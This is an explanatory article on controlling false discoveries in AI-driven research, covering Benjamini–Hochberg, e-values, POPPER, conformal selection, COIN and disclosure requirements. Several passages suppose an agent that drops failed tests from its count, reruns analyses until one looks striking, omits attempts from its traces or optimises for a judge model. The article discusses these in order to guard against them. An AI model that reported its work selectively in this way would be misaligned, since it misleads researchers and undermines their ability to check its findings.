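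Agents can run far more tests than people can. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If 200 of them describe real effects and the tests detect 80% of those, the system gets 160 true findings. At the 5% significance level, it also gets 90 false ones (5% of the other 1,800). About 36% of its findings are therefore false, even though each passed a standard test.

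### Controlling the false discovery rate

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps it at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position k with the limit qk/m.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its limit, and report that finding and every one before it.

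The table applies the procedure to ten invented tests with q at 5%.

| Position | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | No |

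The agent reports the first four findings, including the third, because the fourth finding's p-value is below its limit. Without a correction, it would have reported six. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding, uses a limit of 0.05/10 = 0.005 for every test and would have left only one.

The limits come from estimating the number of false positives. If an agent runs m tests and reports every result with a p-value of t or less, it should expect at most mt false positives. With ten tests and t = 0.019, that is 0.19 false positives among four findings, or just under 5%. With t = 0.045, it is 0.45 among six, or 7.5%, which is too many.

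The procedure works only if m includes every test the agent ran. If the agent dropped the four clear failures and applied the procedure to the other six tests, the last limit would be 0.05 × 6/6 = 0.05, and all six findings would pass.

The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. It also requires valid p-values. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor* warns that code written by a language model may accidentally use validation data during training. The resulting p-values are too low, and correcting for the number of tests can't fix them.

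### E-values

An agent that picks each test after seeing the last result doesn't have a complete list of p-values to sort. It may also keep collecting data until a p-value falls below 0.05, which raises the false positive rate well above 5%. E-values handle both situations better.

An e-value is a number computed from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is true, the e-value is 20 or more at most 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would bring the average above 1. An agent that reports a finding only when the e-value is 20 or more therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%. More generally, a threshold of 1/α keeps the false positive rate at or below α.

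Some Bayes factors are e-values. In the earlier example, a result appears 80% of the time under a true hypothesis and 20% under a false one, so the Bayes factor is 4 if the result appears and 0.25 if it doesn't. When the hypothesis is false, the average Bayes factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, as required. Reporting at the 5% level takes three positive results, whose Bayes factors multiply to 64, because two give only 16.

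Multiplying e-values is valid if each one averages at most 1 given everything that came before it. The chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the agent can check after every test and stop whenever it likes. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair casino has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

Each test also has to add new evidence. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) simulated data that came in clusters of nearly identical observations. When there was nothing to find, the procedure still passed the threshold in 72.8% of cases if it treated every observation as new evidence, but in only 1.3% if it combined each cluster into a single piece of evidence. Ten analyses of one dataset are also a cluster, so an agent can't multiply their e-values.

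### Testing a hypothesis with POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values to build POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal). It repeats these steps:

1. A design agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, and a test for it. The agent sees descriptions of the available datasets but not the data, so it can't choose a test because the result already looks good.
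2. A relevance checker, which is also a language model, rejects tests with too weak a link to the hypothesis.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, and otherwise continues until it has used up its allowance of tests.

The formula e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1, converts a p-value into an e-value. The published ZAP70 example fits κ = 0.5, which makes e equal to 0.5/√p. The first test, for physical interactions between proteins, had a p-value of 1 and so an e-value of 0.5. The second found that ZAP70's activity correlated with that of related genes across tissues. Its p-value of 0.0088 converts to 5.3, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third test failed to run. The fourth linked rare variants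 of the gene to immune traits with a p-value of 0.00047, which brought the product to 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate. The three completed tests alone give twice that product, so the system seems to have counted the failed test as a p-value of 1, which converts to 0.5.

The conversion makes each test much less persuasive. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. In return, the agent can choose its tests as it goes and stop at any point.

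Huang and colleagues measured false positives on datasets whose columns had been shuffled so that no real relationships remained. They measured power, the share of true hypotheses accepted, on the original data. The target error rate was 10%. DiscoveryBench covers six fields, from sociology to engineering, and the other two test sets concern which genes regulate an immune protein.

| Method | DiscoveryBench: false positives | Power | Interleukin-2: false positives | Power | Interferon-gamma: false positives | Power |
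|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 64% | 8.2% | 58% | 8.5% | 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 61% | 34.0% | 90% | 30.0% | 72% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% | 74% | 26.4% | 80% | 17.3% | 65% |
| Language model estimates the strength of evidence | 15.2% | 43% | 1.6% | 19% | 18.0% | 36% |

POPPER kept to the target, allowing for variation between runs, but the alternatives in the table did not do so consistently. Fisher's method assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point. The last row shows again that a language model's own likelihoods are a poor substitute for a statistical test.

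Relevance matters because the error guarantee assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, every test's null hypothesis is true. Suppose a gene has no effect on interleukin-2, but the agent tests whether the gene is more active in immune cells than elsewhere. The gene may well be more active there for unrelated reasons, and a tiny p-value would then count as strong evidence for the false hypothesis that it affects interleukin-2. The checker was somewhat lenient, rating 85% of a sample of 90 proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters passed 77%.

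Shuffled data may also understate the error rates in practice. Real datasets contain many correlations that have nothing to do with the proposed cause, and shuffling removes them. A false hypothesis is therefore easier to "confirm" on real data than on shuffled data.

The results also depend on the model. POPPER normally ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, and with OpenAI's o1 it accepted 3%. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may choose and run tests better. But the e-values can't correct for p-values that the model computes wrongly. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of failure, at 36%.

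### Testing many hypotheses in sequence

POPPER limits the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. If an agent used it on 100 false hypotheses with a 10% error rate, it could accept about ten of them. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the false discovery rate to future work.

Guo studied this problem in a system that keeps modifying a model and adopts the changes that seem to help. A false adoption does lasting damage because the system compares every later change with the modified model. In a simulation with 500 useless changes, a test that was valid for any single change led to at least one false adoption 99.9% of the time.

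One solution is e-LOND, a rule that raises the threshold for each test. With a target FDR of α, test t needs an e-value of at least

1 / (α × γₜ × (R + 1))

where γₜ is the share of the error budget set aside for that test and R is the number of findings accepted so far. The shares can add up to at most 1. If the agent divides the budget equally among 100 tests and wants an FDR of 5%, its first finding needs an e-value of 1/(0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000. After three accepted findings, the next needs only 500.

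Such high thresholds miss real improvements, but how many they miss depends on the rule. On simulated streams where 5% of changes were real, e-LOND detected 62% of the real changes and a newer rule, e-LORD, detected 89%. Both had a measured FDR below 0.1%.

The agent must also choose a claim before looking at the data that will test it. In another of Guo's simulations, a useless change chosen in advance passed a threshold of 20 in 0.05% of trials. When the system instead picked the best-looking of 64 variants and tested it on the same data, the rate rose to 3.8%, which stayed below the 5% limit only because the test was very conservative. Testing the chosen variant on fresh data lowered the rate to 0.06%, so an agent can explore freely if it saves some data for the final test.

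Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Guo tested e-LOND on a problem where some changes improved results on the development data but made them worse on a second dataset. When e-LOND used only the development data, its FDR was 62%, counting a change as a false discovery unless it improved results on both datasets. Requiring evidence from both led to no false adoptions in 5,000 simulated runs, but cut the share of real improvements detected from 46% to between 19% and 25%. Guo's experiments used simulations and small machine-learning problems, not research agents built on language models.

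### Choosing candidates from a long list

An agent often has predictions rather than test results, for example when it screens a library of compounds to decide which to send to the laboratory. Conformal sets don't solve this problem, because their coverage is an average over the whole library. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, showed this failure on a screen for HIV drugs in which only 3% of compounds were active. When they picked every compound whose 90% prediction set contained only "active", about 80% of the picks were inactive, and even with 99% sets, more than 35% were inactive.

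In a library of 1,000 compounds, 30 of them active, 90% coverage allows errors on 100. If all 100 errors are inactive compounds that the model calls active, these false positives outnumber the real finds even when the screen catches all 30 active compounds.

Jin and Candès instead compute a p-value for each candidate and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "active", one version works like this:

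1. Take n compounds with known outcomes that played no part in training the model.
2. For each new candidate, count the inactive compounds among them that the model scored higher than the candidate.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1 to get the p-value.

Suppose there are 999 calibration compounds, and four inactive ones scored higher than a candidate. The candidate's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If the agent is choosing from 200 candidates with an FDR target of 10%, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.1 × 10/200 = 0.005. The candidate is therefore selected if at least ten candidates, including itself, have p-values of 0.005 or less.

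The guarantee holds for any prediction model, but a poor model will produce short or empty lists. It requires calibration compounds that are exchangeable with the candidates, such as a random sample from the same library. Large libraries require many calibration compounds. To select 20 compounds from 10,000 at a 10% FDR, the agent needs p-values of 0.0002 or less, which are impossible with fewer than 4,999 calibration compounds.

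### Answering only some questions

*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, applies a similar idea to an agent that must either give a single answer or decline. It assigns each answer an uncertainty score, and the agent answers only if the score is below a cutoff. For each possible cutoff, COIN counts the errors among the calibration answers below it and computes a 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then chooses the highest cutoff at which this bound, and the bound at every lower cutoff, stays within the permitted error rate.

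For example, suppose the limit is 10% and a cutoff lets through 100 calibration answers. If four are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 9% and the cutoff passes. If five are wrong, the bound is just over 10% and the cutoff fails. Because the bound allows for chance variation in the calibration set, the error rate on the calibration cases has to be below 10% to support a 10% limit on new ones.

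On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, COIN kept 85% of a model's correct answers at a 15% error limit, while Conformal Alignment, which uses conformal selection, kept 49%. At a 19% limit, COIN kept all the correct answers, but the model's overall error rate was only about 16%, so COIN could meet the limit without declining any answers.

The comparison favours COIN because Wang and colleagues gave a method zero credit in any trial where its error rate exceeded the limit. Conformal Alignment controls only the average error rate, so it can exceed the limit in some trials even when it works as intended. The tests also used short questions and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and COIN's guarantee depends on new questions coming from the same source as the calibration questions. COIN could suit an agent's routine lookups better than its new hypotheses.

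### From a probability to an action

A list of findings can meet an FDR target and still include a claim that isn't worth reporting. If nine claims each have a 99% chance of being true and a tenth has a 30% chance, the expected share of false claims is 7.9%. This meets a 10% target, even though the tenth claim is probably false.

To decide whether to report a claim, the agent needs a calibrated probability p that the claim is true, the gain G from reporting a true claim, and the loss L from reporting a false one. The expected value of reporting is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + G). The agent should therefore report only claims above 50% probability if the loss equals the gain, above 90% if the loss is nine times the gain, and above 99% if it is 99 times the gain. Humans decide the values of G and L, which differ between a suggestion for the next experiment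 and a claim about the safety of a drug.

Below the threshold, the agent can abstain, run another experiment or ask a human expert. The table compares these options when reporting a true claim scores 1 point and reporting a false one loses 9. The experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert approves 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The figures don't account for the resources the experiment uses or the expert's time.

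| Probability that the claim is true | Abstain | Report now | Report if the experiment is positive | Report if the expert approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −6.00 | −1.02 | −0.03 |
| 80% | 0 | −1.00 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

At a probability of 80%, the agent shouldn't report the claim yet. Running the experiment is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.28, and asking the expert is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.67. At 95%, reporting now is worthwhile, so the experiment adds only 0.17. At 30%, neither the experiment nor the expert is worth paying for, because even a positive result or the expert's approval would leave the probability below 90%. An experiment with high expected information gain can therefore waste money if no result would change the decision.

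When an agent abstains, it loses the value of any true claims it withholds, and the table doesn't count that loss. Abstention also depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. Ding and colleagues cite research finding that abstention often fails when a model is most uncertain, which is when it matters most.

Another experiment takes money and time, and gives the agent another chance of a false positive. An agent that keeps testing a claim it is 80% confident in until a test comes out positive has to count every attempt, for example by multiplying the e-values from all of them.

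Asking a person is slow, and people make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues gave the interleukin-2 task to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, whose error rate and power were close to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster. Nine people are too few to reveal a small difference, but an expert who is right 95% of the time may be hard to find for a new hypothesis. It makes sense to ask experts only about claims near the threshold, where their answer is most likely to change the decision.

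### Keeping weak claims provisional

An agent can investigate a claim further before deciding whether to report or drop it. Chen and colleagues built StatefulDiscovery, which keeps a written record of each line of investigation. The record lists a main hypothesis, its alternatives, and checks for artefacts and robustness. After each round of analysis, the agent marks every hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive, and then decides whether to continue, switch to something else or stop.

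In one investigation, faster reading was associated with a larger loss of accuracy in dyslexic readers than in others. The effect was statistically significant and differences between pages didn't explain it, but a bootstrap check was inconclusive. The agent marked the hypothesis as partially supported, worded the claim cautiously and left the broader explanation open.

On the 40 open-ended tasks, a judge model rated 64 of the system's 261 claims (24.5%) as good, meaning they scored at least 4 out of 5 for both evidential support and value. The closest competitor, SAGA, had 52 good claims out of 250 (20.8%). The system produced 23% more good claims than SAGA, but the difference between their rates is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A plain agent with the same model had 47 good claims out of 381 (12.3%), so the system's advantage over it is much clearer.

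StatefulDiscovery's claims had a lower mean support rating than the plain agent's (3.76 versus 4.22), but the plain agent made safer and less interesting claims. The written record seemed to help, because support fell to 3.11 and the share of good claims fell to 13.0% when the agent had to rely on its conversation history instead.

In the experiments, caution also reduced the number of good claims. Adding the step that judges each hypothesis raised the share of good claims from 22.4% to 26.8%, but their number fell from 62 to 38, while weak claims fell from 215 to 104. These were separate runs, so the comparison is rough, but the step seems to have removed about half of the weak claims and two fifths of the good ones. Letting the agent choose where to look next brought the number of good claims back up to 64.

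All of these figures rely on Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Its support ratings were within one point of the human experts' average for 86% of a sample of claims, while the two experts were within one point of each other for 97%. A one-point error can move a claim across the cutoff of 4. A second judge, GPT-5.5, also preferred StatefulDiscovery's claims on 27 tasks and SAGA's on 7, but it compared whole sets of claims and didn't recheck individual ratings. It is safer to use scores like these to compare systems than to optimise for them, because optimising for a judge can make claims less accurate.

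The judge also saw the evidence for each claim but not the analyses that produced no findings. Each agent could run code up to 40 times per task, so a striking result from the fortieth run could get the same rating as one from the first.

### What a report must disclose

A reader can check an agent's confidence only with information that most papers treat as optional.

| What to disclose | What a reader can check |
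|---|---|
| Every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether the correction used the right number of tests |
| The selection rule, and when the team chose it | Whether the results influenced the choice of findings |
| Seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) | Whether the same code gives the same result again |
| Traces | Whether the agent did the work it describes, and how often it tried |
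| Calibration cases, with their scores and outcomes | Whether the probabilities and ranges were accurate, and whether those cases resemble the new ones |

Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems. Code was available for 20 (83%), but seeds or traces for only nine (38%). For 16 (67%), the team disclosed how it selected its results. Code shows how an agent works, but not whether the published result came from the first run or the fiftieth.

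The figure for selection is less certain than the others. One person did the main coding, and a second checked ten systems using only the papers' abstracts. The two agreed on 90% of the labels for released material but only 60% of those for selection. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs, and they had no category for calibration data, so the survey gives no rate for it.

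Seeds are less useful when an agent calls a commercial model, because the provider may change the model or not allow exact repetition. Traces are then the better record, if software writes them automatically and the agent can't leave anything out. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor* similarly uses software to enforce the statistics, with a program that prevents an agent from testing a hypothesis without updating the running correction for multiple tests.

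With such a record, a reader can redo the selection. Suppose a report describes the ten tests and four findings from the Benjamini–Hochberg example, but the traces contain 20 more tests, all with p-values above 0.05. With 30 tests, each limit shrinks to a third of its size, and only the first finding still passes.
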